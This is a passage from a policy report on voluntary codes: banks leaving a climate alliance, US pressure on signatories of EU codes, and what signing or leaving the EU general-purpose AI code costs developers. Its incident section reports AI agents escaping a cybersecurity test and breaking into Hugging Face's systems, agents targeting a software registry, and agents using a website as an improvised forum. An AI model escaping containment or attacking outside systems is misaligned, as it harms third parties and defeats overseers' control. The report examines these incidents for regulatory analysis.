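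The departures could be a cascade, in which each exit makes the next one more likely, or separate responses to the same election. If they were separate responses, the banks most exposed to American politics should have left first, soon after the election, and banks with little American business should mostly have stayed. In a cascade, departures should speed up and spread to banks that the election barely affected.

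The first wave of departures fits the election better. All six banks were American and left before Trump took office on 20 January. The approaching inauguration gave them a common deadline, so the four departures within eight days needn't have been imitation. But the other banks may also have waited for Goldman Sachs to attract the first criticism, which the dates can't rule out.

HSBC, Barclays and UBS left more than eight months after the election, when the alliance had already voted in April to loosen its commitments. If the banks' main problem had been how demanding the commitments were, that vote should have helped to keep them. The largest American banks had also left, which made membership less prestigious and made the remaining members stand out more. All three banks have American businesses, so politics probably still mattered, but these later departures look more like a cascade,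 with earlier exits prompting later ones.

A similar group for asset managers suspended its activities soon after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025 (ESG Dive, 2025). This suggests that losing one very large member can be enough to make a group suspend its work.

It is less clear how much the banks gave up by leaving. The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, reported in *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) that banks had made little progress on climate change or had weakened their efforts, and that 61% of the banks assessed had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. Because the assessment appeared less than three weeks after the alliance closed, much of this weakness must date from when the alliance still existed.

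### American pressure on signatories of European codes

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, criticising the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and two British laws. The recipients named by the FTC include Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which had signed the EU disinformation code, and X, which had signed the hate speech code. Ferguson referred to the "laws, demands, or expected demands" of foreign governments, which is broad enough to include commitments a company makes to satisfy the European Commission, though he did not mention codes.

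His legal argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. He reasoned that Americans don't expect a company to censor them to please a foreign government, so a company that does this may be deceiving them, especially if it hides the reason. He also warned in the FTC letter that applying a foreign country's rules to people outside that country might be unfair. No court had endorsed the chairman's view of the law.

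In practice, Ferguson mainly targeted companies' habit of applying one policy worldwide because it is simpler. A signatory can reduce its risk by applying its European commitments only in Europe, much as X hides some posts only in the country where they are illegal. That makes a code more expensive to follow but doesn't require the company to leave.

The FTC's two positions on transatlantic promises are in tension. Under the Data Privacy Framework, it uses the law against deception to make American companies keep promises about Europeans' data. But in his letter, Ferguson warns companies that keeping other promises to European authorities could itself deceive Americans.

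The American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the GPAI Code when the Commission published the first signatories in August 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed, and xAI had signed in part. Meta's refusal shows that an American company could decline, although signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

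The State Department went further, but mainly against individuals. Its May 2025 visa policy targeted foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans, and an internal memorandum listed fining platforms as an example of censorship. After the Commission fined X in December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the United States, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had announced Twitter's exit from the disinformation code, and four leaders of groups that work on online hate or disinformation.

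That month the department also told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or trust and safety. Officers were to seek a finding that applicants who had done such work were ineligible. This instruction affects signatories more directly than the ban on Breton, because they need people with these skills to carry out a code.

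A coalition of about 500 researchers and organisations sued over the policy. It told the court that some members had narrowed their research, refused to speak publicly or stopped attending conferences. On 14 July 2026 the court suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by burdening speech because of its viewpoint. The ruling was preliminary, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists a dispute over the order's meaning as unresolved.

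In October 2026 Lithuania, Canada and the EU's diplomatic service withdrew their support from a disinformation conference in Vilnius, whose programme included a session on the United States as a threat. The State Department had asked embassies to raise concerns, according to *US pressure prompts Lithuania, Canada and EU service to drop support* (Daily Baltic, 2026). *Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics* (Jahangir and Fleck, 2026) describes tape covering the three sponsors' logos on the conference banners. The diplomatic service doesn't enforce the DSA, so its withdrawal is only weak evidence that the Commission will give way too, but a company wondering how firmly the EU will defend its codes could reasonably have taken note of it.

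### Censorship or intimidation?

American critics argue that European codes are voluntary in name only. They say that the European Commission uses the threat of fines to get platforms to remove lawful speech, and that platforms then apply the same rules to Americans. Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, rejects this in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*. Kaye says that there is no censorship or viewpoint discrimination, and that the Trump administration is itself spreading disinformation about European law.

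The fine on X supports Kaye's view, since it concerned checkmarks, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The critics have a better example in Breton's 2024 letter to Musk, which warned of penalties if X did not curb illegal content. A company could take such a letter as a demand to remove more than the law requires. Vander Maelen and Griffin, who are not allies of the Trump administration, had raised a similar worry about "voluntary" suppression of lawful speech.

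Barring researchers from the country is a poor remedy for that complaint, even if it has merit. None of the five people held public office when Rubio acted, and none could fine a platform. The court's preliminary finding also supports those who call the policy intimidation, although it doesn't settle whether the Commission has pressed platforms too hard.

### Which signatories changed course

The climate alliance lost its largest American members, and the advertisers' federation shut down GARM and promised not to replace it. The signatories of the European codes have behaved differently. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok made large cuts to their commitments under the disinformation code in January 2025, before the visa policy or Ferguson's letter, so neither can explain those cuts. Meta and TikTok were still reporting under the code in 2026. X was fighting the Commission over other duties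 but agreed to take part in the hate speech code's monitoring exercise in late 2025. There is no sign that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI has withdrawn from the GPAI Code because of American criticism.

The European codes' legal benefits may have helped keep the technology companies in, but these companies also faced less legal pressure than GARM and the agencies. They received a warning letter and could easily afford to defend themselves, while GARM faced a lawsuit it could not afford and the agencies faced formal complaints.

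Platforms also had less to gain from leaving than banks did. A bank that left the climate alliance was no longer part of the arrangement that lawmakers were attacking. A platform that leaves the disinformation code is still subject to the DSA, which is what Ferguson objected to, so most of the political pressure on it would remain. It would also still have to satisfy the Commission, with one fewer way to show compliance.

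## What signing the EU code for general-purpose AI gives a developer and what leaving would cost

A developer that leaves all or part of the GPAI Code must still comply with the AI Act, but it loses an easier way to show that it does. The value of that easier way depends on the code's legal effect, which people often overestimate.

### The three chapters and the duties behind them

The code has three chapters, and each helps providers meet particular duties under the AI Act:

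- Transparency (Article 53). Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do.
- Copyright (Article 53). Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data.
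- Safety and Security (Article 55). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and attack-test them, assess and reduce the risks, deal with serious incidents and report them, and maintain adequate cybersecurity, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises.

Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission says that only a small number of providers have models with systemic risk. Other providers can sign the Safety and Security chapter, but must name the models it will cover.

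Article 53 also requires every provider to publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

The Transparency chapter mostly saves work, since it includes a form that providers can fill in. The Safety and Security chapter matters more because Article 55 is so broad. For example, the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* requires a provider to evaluate its model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The Safety and Security chapter describes practices that the Commission accepts.

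### Why following the code is not proof of compliance

Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 55 applies the same rules to models with systemic risk.

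EU legislators confirmed this reading when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says these codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

If the AI Office thinks that a signatory has done too little to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, it can decide that following the code was not enough. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the AI Office would have to show that the standard didn't cover the duty or that the developer had broken the law anyway.

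The difference is probably smaller in practice. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission would lose credibility if it penalised a developer that had faithfully followed every measure. But it assessed only the text of the code, so it can still find that a particular company followed it badly.

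No developer of general-purpose models seems to have the stronger protection yet, because the EU does not appear to have published a harmonised standard for such models. Standards for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately, are also late. Partly for that reason, the European Parliament and Council postponed the main rules on those systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

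The July 2026 amendments changed little in the provisions that matter most to signatories:

| Provision of the AI Act | Effect | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 40 | Gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards | The Commission must request further standards, but only for high-risk systems |
| Article 53(4) | Lets any provider use a code to demonstrate compliance with Article 53 | None |
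| Article 55(2) | Does the same for the systemic-risk duties | None |
| Article 56 | Governs how codes are written, assessed and reviewed | The Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act |
| Article 101 | Sets the fines for providers of general-purpose models | None |

An implementing act is a binding measure on how to apply a law. The Commission could previously have used one to approve the code and give it general validity across the EU. Now it only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. (Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, but recital 41 makes clear that an adequate one is enough.)

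Under the amended Article 56, the Commission can still impose common rules for meeting Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. A developer couldn't escape those rules by leaving the code. One departure is unlikely to trigger them, since the AI Office assesses whether the code covers the legal duties. But the Commission must also monitor whether participants are achieving the code's objectives, and it would struggle to conclude that they were if most of the leading developers had left.

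The code's main legal benefit may also be temporary. Read literally, Article 53(4) lets providers rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. Signatories could then get a presumption of conformity by following the standard, and would have much less reason to stay in the code. The AI Office may prevent this by adapting the code, since Article 56 requires it to encourage reviews "in light of emerging standards".

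### What the Commission offers signatories

The European Commission has described several advantages of signing:

- It will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code.
- It will trust them more, because they are open about the measures they take.
- They should have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.
- It will take their commitments into account if it fines them.

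Only the rule about fines is part of the AI Act. The rest describes how the Commission intends to use its discretion, so it could change its approach without any change in the law.

The focus on adherence is probably the most valuable advantage of signing. A signatory mainly has to show that it followed the code, whereas a company outside the code must first persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. That could be difficult, because experts disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities.

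Signatories have also set up a Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. A developer that takes part may be able to influence how the AI Office interprets a vague measure before any dispute arises.

Developers that sign the code can still face questions from the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

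### What a developer outside the code has to do

A developer that does not sign the code has the same duties under the AI Act but must show for itself that it meets them. The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the code. A company that rejected the code as too burdensome may therefore still have to work through it in detail.

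The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, throughout each model's life. It says it will know less about how these companies comply and will need more detail, including about changes to their models. This is reasonable, but it is also a convenient way to make staying outside the code unattractive.

Each extra request also adds legal risk, because the provider could mishandle it. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request for information, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or fails to provide access to a model for evaluation. It can do this even if the model complies with the Act.

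The AI Office may also use the code to assess companies that never signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents AI providers before the regulator, so he has seen the process first-hand, but he also has a commercial interest in companies taking it seriously.

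Leaving the code may free a developer from less than it hopes. But a non-signatory legally has to satisfy the AI Act rather than the code, so a developer with different but equally good methods should be able to defend them.

### Three ways to leave

A signatory can withdraw from the whole code at any time. The Commission's FAQ doesn't mention a notice period, a duty to give reasons or any obligations that continue afterwards. Withdrawing is much simpler than leaving the Data Privacy Framework, which requires a departing company to account for the data it keeps. After withdrawing from the code, a developer has to demonstrate compliance like any other non-signatory.

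A developer that leaves the code may be in a slightly worse position than one that never signed. The AI Office would know what the developer had promised, and could ask which of those measures it had stopped taking and why. But the office would already have much of the developer's documentation, so it might need to ask fewer basic questions.

A developer can also opt out of individual chapters, as xAI did with two of the three chapters when it signed. The developer then loses the code's help with the duties those chapters cover but keeps it for the others. For a frontier AI developer, opting out of the Safety and Security chapter would matter most, because it most needs an accepted method for meeting its duties under Article 55.

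The Commission describes opting out only by chapter. If developers can't opt out of anything smaller, one that dislikes a single safety measure can't drop it the way platforms dropped measures under the disinformation code. It would have to give up the whole chapter, keep the commitment, or quietly fail to carry it out. This makes it harder for developers to reduce their formal commitments, but it may also encourage them to keep some in name only.

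The third way to leave is to do nothing when the code changes. Signatories will receive the new text and an invitation to sign it. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. The code was published in July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027. The office can update the code sooner if technology or risks change.

The Commission hasn't explained what happens to a signatory that ignores the invitation. Presumably its old signature would remain but bring little benefit once the Commission no longer considered the old text adequate. A developer could therefore in effect leave the code without announcing it, which would probably attract less criticism than Twitter's exit from the disinformation code did.

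Each revision is a chance to strengthen the code, but it also needs new signatures, which gives the leading developers an opportunity to use their bargaining power to ask for easier terms.

### How much would the risk of a fine have to change?

Under Article 101, the maximum fine for a provider with annual worldwide turnover T is

maximum fine = the larger of 3% × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that level, the €15 million limit applies, which is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

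Take an invented developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Its maximum fine is €600 million. Suppose that staying in the code costs it €6 million a year more than complying with the AI Act in some other way. If signing affects only the chance of a fine, the code pays for itself when

Δp × F ≥ K

- Δp is the amount by which signing reduces the yearly chance of a fine.
- F is the size of the fine.
- K is the extra yearly cost of the code.

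The left-hand side is E, the enforcement saving from the earlier inequality. At the maximum fine, the developer breaks even if the code lowers its annual chance of that fine by 6 ÷ 600, or one percentage point, such as from 3% to 2%. This excludes any other benefit.

The required reduction grows quickly as the expected fine gets smaller:

| Fine the developer expects | Reduction in yearly chance needed to cover €6 million |
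|---|---|
| €600 million (the maximum) | 1 percentage point |
| €300 million | 2 percentage points |
| €120 million (what the Commission fined X under the DSA) | 5 percentage points |
| €60 million | 10 percentage points |

Signing might also reduce the size of the fine, since the Commission must take code commitments into account. If the developer would face a 4% yearly chance of a €300 million fine outside the code, its expected cost is €12 million a year. If it would face a 3% chance of a €200 million fine as a signatory, the expected cost falls to €6 million. Signing then saves €6 million a year, exactly the cost of the code, without a dramatic change in either the chance or the size of the fine.

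The chance of a fine is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody knows it. The Commission could not fine these providers until August 2026, and there is no sign that it has fined one yet. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

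The less likely a developer is to be fined outside the code, the less signing can save it in fines. If the invented developer faced only a 0.5% yearly chance of the maximum fine outside the code, signing would save it at most €3 million a year on average, half of what the code costs, even if it removed the risk entirely. The code's value therefore depends heavily on whether the developer expects the AI Office to use its powers.

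The maximum is also a poor guide to the likely fine. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and must set a proportionate fine. The developer can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These points all reduce the value of signing, but the €6 million cost (K) may also be an overestimate. A developer that left would still have to evaluate its models, reduce risks and report incidents, and it would have new work, such as preparing a gap analysis and answering more requests. For a company that already does most of what the code describes, K could be close to zero or even negative, and staying in would then be worthwhile even if the Commission never fines anyone.

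The calculation also leaves out sanctions other than fines. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to take corrective measures and, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that earns several billion euros a year in Europe might fear losing those sales more than being fined. But it would also have to weigh the political drawbacks of membership, such as American hostility to European codes.

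### Could signing make a developer easier to punish?

All of this assumes that signing lowers the risk of a penalty. A cautious lawyer could argue that it raises the risk, because the regulator can check whether a company has kept specific promises.

Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter requires a provider to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The provider must describe this allocation in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An investigator could check fairly quickly whether anyone at the company was responsible for assurance. Under Article 55 alone, the company could argue that it managed its risks well with a different structure.

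Other promises are risky because they are vague. Commitment 8 also requires providers to promote a "healthy risk culture", which a company would find hard to prove. The Commission published its report on the commitment in October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, partly because the measure on allocating responsibilities needed clarification. The report's detailed checklist should help signatories comply, but it also gives the AI Office more specific points on which to find them falling short.

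The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the AI Act only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that had promised a safeguard in writing and then neglected it would struggle to call the breach an innocent mistake. But a developer that kept its promises could argue that it wasn't negligent because it followed a code the Commission had found adequate.

Platforms made a similar argument about legal risk when they cut their commitments under the disinformation code. Interface finds the argument unconvincing because the platforms gave up measures they had helped to write and must now prove that their replacements comply with the law. This objection is even stronger for the GPAI Code, since the Commission has said openly that it will ask non-signatories for more evidence.

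Breaking the code is not in itself a ground for a fine under Article 101. The Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the AI Act, failed to provide information or access, or failed to comply with a measure the Commission had requested. A broken commitment could help prove one of these or affect the size of the fine, but a developer that missed a minor measure in the code while still meeting its legal duties should be safe from a fine.

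A developer that refuses to sign must still tell the AI Office specifically what it does instead, and the Commission can fine it if that description is misleading. But it can choose which specifics to offer, and it can change its methods without breaking a public promise. That freedom is much more useful to a developer whose safety methods differ greatly from the code's than to one that already follows most of them.

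## Which AI developers signed the EU code, refused it or signed part of it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the GPAI Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed one chapter. Meta refused the code, and the main Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. No large signatory is known to have left by early December 2026, although the AI Office gained the power to fine them in August and has since questioned at least two of them about security incidents.

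### What the companies said

On 11 July 2025, the day after the code came out, OpenAI announced that it would sign. In an update to its primer, *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), it explained that it planned to use the code to demonstrate compliance and that signing reinforced safety measures it already had. Its main example was its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, which sets rules for managing severe risks. The framework does predate the code, although any company announcing its signature would naturally say that it was already doing the work. OpenAI had also taken part in drafting the code. The extra cost of signing (K in the earlier inequality) may therefore have been small.

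Google signed the code despite concerns about it. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, wrote that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. But he still worried that the AI Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). TechInformed reported that most of the biggest developers signed despite misgivings.

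Meta made a similar complaint but refused to sign, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". A company's statements about EU regulation therefore don't reliably predict whether it will sign.

Meta could also have signed only part of the code. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that the Commission had already said signatories could opt out of chapters. If Meta had objected only to the copyright rules, it could have signed the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did two weeks later. Either its objection was broader, or it didn't think the legal help from signing that chapter was worth having.

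xAI accepted the chapter for the most capable models and left out the two that help with every provider's duties. This makes some legal sense, because an accepted method helps most with the vague safety duties. On copyright, by contrast, a specific public promise about training data might help a rights holder who sues the company. This is an inference from what xAI signed, and it doesn't explain why xAI also left out the Transparency chapter, which mostly saves work.

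The Chinese developers' absence is harder to interpret, because none of them seems to have explained it publicly. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so staying out of the code doesn't exempt them from the Act. They may care less about their standing with European regulators than American companies with large European businesses do. Several also release models that anyone can download. An order to withdraw one of these models would be less of a threat, since copies would remain in circulation.

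### Did eight signatories withdraw?

The European Commission listed 26 full signatories at the start of August 2025 and 21 in September 2026. Eight names had disappeared from the list and three had been added.

| Where the name appears | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Both lists (18) | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
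| August 2025 only (8) | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |
| September 2026 only (3) | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |

Both lists mention xAI separately.

After a year, 69% of the original full signatories remained. They included all six large developers that had signed in full, and none of the eight missing organisations is well known for building general-purpose models.

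Neither the European Commission nor the eight organisations appear to have said why the names disappeared. Some organisations may have withdrawn, and others may have changed their names. An intermediate version of the Commission's list has "re-inventa" in place of Re-AuditIA, which suggests that one organisation changed its name, but neither name is on the later list.

The European Commission allowed any "potential future provider" to sign, so some of the eight may never have provided a model covered by the code. The Commission also publishes only the names of signatories that agree to be listed, so an organisation missing from the list could still be a signatory.

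The European Commission's list of 1 August 2026 no longer included any of the eight names. The AI Office's enforcement powers began the next day. Small organisations may have left because the law was about to become enforceable, or the Commission may have removed organisations that had no model to regulate. The second explanation seems likelier given which names disappeared, but without a statement from either side, there is too little evidence to count the eight as withdrawals.

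The Commission had asked companies with existing models to sign before August 2025 but set no deadline. Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, and the French software company LINAGORA signed after the initial publicity had passed, so they presumably saw some practical use in signing. That makes them slightly better evidence of the code's appeal than the earlier signatories.

### What signatories did in the first year

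Most signatories joined the Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its members when it first met on 30 January 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* explains that members may comment on guidance, but that the AI Office must still hold its formal public consultations. The office must call only one meeting a year, but the Taskforce held its fourth on 17 July.

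At that meeting the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). These clauses in a developer's own safety framework cover situations in which a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system and the developer considers advancing its own models in response. The AI Office said developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

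Like TikTok's condition on fact-checking, the clauses make a company's promises depend partly on what its rivals do. They could allow a developer to take more risk without leaving the code or opting out of a chapter, so anyone tracking whether developers remain bound would also have to read their safety frameworks.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, about ten months after signing the code. According to OpenAI (2026), the framework explains how the company's practices line up with the code and with a Californian law, and covers risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

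Keeping two documents lets OpenAI separate the practices it reports to regulators as compliance from those it follows by choice. If it later dropped an optional practice, it might not have to change the document for regulators.

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a general account of its compliance. The post supports the code and describes it as a shared framework for "transparency, safety, and security", which leaves out copyright, the subject of one of the code's three chapters. The post also doesn't mention that OpenAI's models had recently broken into another company's systems.

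The Taskforce still spends some of its time on copyright. In July the AI Office went through a measure that requires signatories to help rights holders find out which web crawlers collect training data and whether those crawlers obey websites' instructions to stay away. Signatories must also publish the other methods they use to respect rights holders' wishes. Developers that prefer to keep their data collection private may find these some of the code's least attractive requirements.

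### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Companies have longer to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, so WSGR Data Advisor (2026) advises providers to work out which of their models are already covered. The extra time probably helps frontier AI developers very little, because they replace their models quickly.

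The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on others' models, according to Mätzler. Through these, it could learn that a developer follows the code in name only, which the developer's own reports wouldn't show. For example, a company that builds on a model would know if the developer hadn't supplied the documentation it promised.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders,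 and how they monitored use after release.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent these questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This sounds like the lighter treatment the Commission had promised signatories, but she didn't name the companies or say whether those not sent the questions had signed.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The public list of signatories had only 22 companies, counting xAI, so at least nine of the companies questioned were not on it. Some signatories may also have received the questions. Signatories must still publish a summary, and Euractiv had found earlier that many developers provided only brief information or none.

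A company that ignores a formal request will receive another and can then be fined. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued before enforcement began that the office's choices in its first months would decide whether developers treated the code as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture". So far the office has asked questions and announced no penalty, but it is still early to judge.

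### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web called it the first documented case of an autonomous AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's live systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and reported it to the AI Office.

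Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". To make reporting easier, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also covers "near misses", which the Act does not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, explains that signatories don't have to report these to the AI Office but must take them into account when identifying risks. If near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, a signatory must reassess its whole safety framework.

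OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is a modest success for this system, although the report's timing is unclear. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If he was right, the AI Office received the report only after the public knew about the break-in.

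OpenAI's record on other incidents is weaker. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had been in contact about this but had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

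In another incident, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv says OpenAI didn't report this one either. Hennis says it did, but Euractiv is probably the better source because it was in direct contact with the Commission.

OpenAI appears to have filed a formal report on only the most serious of these three incidents. Euractiv suggests the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. That isn't necessarily a breach, since the Act is vague about how serious an incident has to be. For example, nobody was hurt in the website incident, and Hennis doubts it met the legal definition. The two less serious incidents could still count as near misses under the code, but outsiders can't see whether OpenAI treated them that way.

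In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Media reports and outside researchers had already exposed the gaps, so publicity may have influenced the company more than the code did.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because they began during testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch agrees that this incident was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

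If Scannell is right, the code could matter more than the law here, because a signatory might have promised to deal with events for which the Act doesn't hold it responsible. But the Commission can't fine a company just for breaking the code, so it would have little power to enforce that promise.

The break-in also tested how much signing the code helps a company. In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

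Signing the code therefore didn't protect either company from formal questions, although nobody knows how the AI Office would have treated a non-signatory after a similar incident. Neither company seems to have left in response. Leaving wouldn't have ended the questions, and doing so during an inquiry would have looked suspicious.

Campaigners doubt that the AI Office can check the answers. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, note in an open letter that Uuk describes that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop its own means of verifying those claims. Until it does, developers that remain in the code may face little more scrutiny than chemical companies did when they assessed their own progress under Responsible Care.

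### The code that Meta did sign

A year after refusing the GPAI Code, Meta signed another code under the EU's AI Act, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which helps companies meet the Act's labelling rules. These rules require AI-generated or altered images, videos and audio to carry markings that software can detect, and deepfakes to carry clear labels. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by 31 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

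OpenAI was among the signatories. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, found Meta's signature striking because the company had opposed European rules and standards on ideological grounds. He concluded that Meta had evidently come to see the European approach as intelligent.

Meta still hasn't signed the GPAI Code, seemingly because of something about that code in particular. A change of mind doesn't explain it, and Meta probably never opposed EU codes in general. Facebook and Instagram stayed in the disinformation code and signed the revised hate speech code in January 2025, six months before Meta refused the GPAI Code.

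The labelling code is much narrower than the GPAI Code, which covers how a developer collects data, tests its models and organises responsibility for risk. The law already requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark, so the labelling code mainly deals with how to add one. Companies can also use existing tools. OpenAI, for example, combines Content Credentials, which attach information about a file's origin, with SynthID, an invisible watermark.

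The number of signatories may matter too. A large platform would stand out if it didn't sign a code with more than 180 signatories, particularly on a subject as popular as labelling deepfakes. Meta also stood out when it refused the GPAI Code, but it could point to its position on innovation.

### Cost, legal exposure, timing and content

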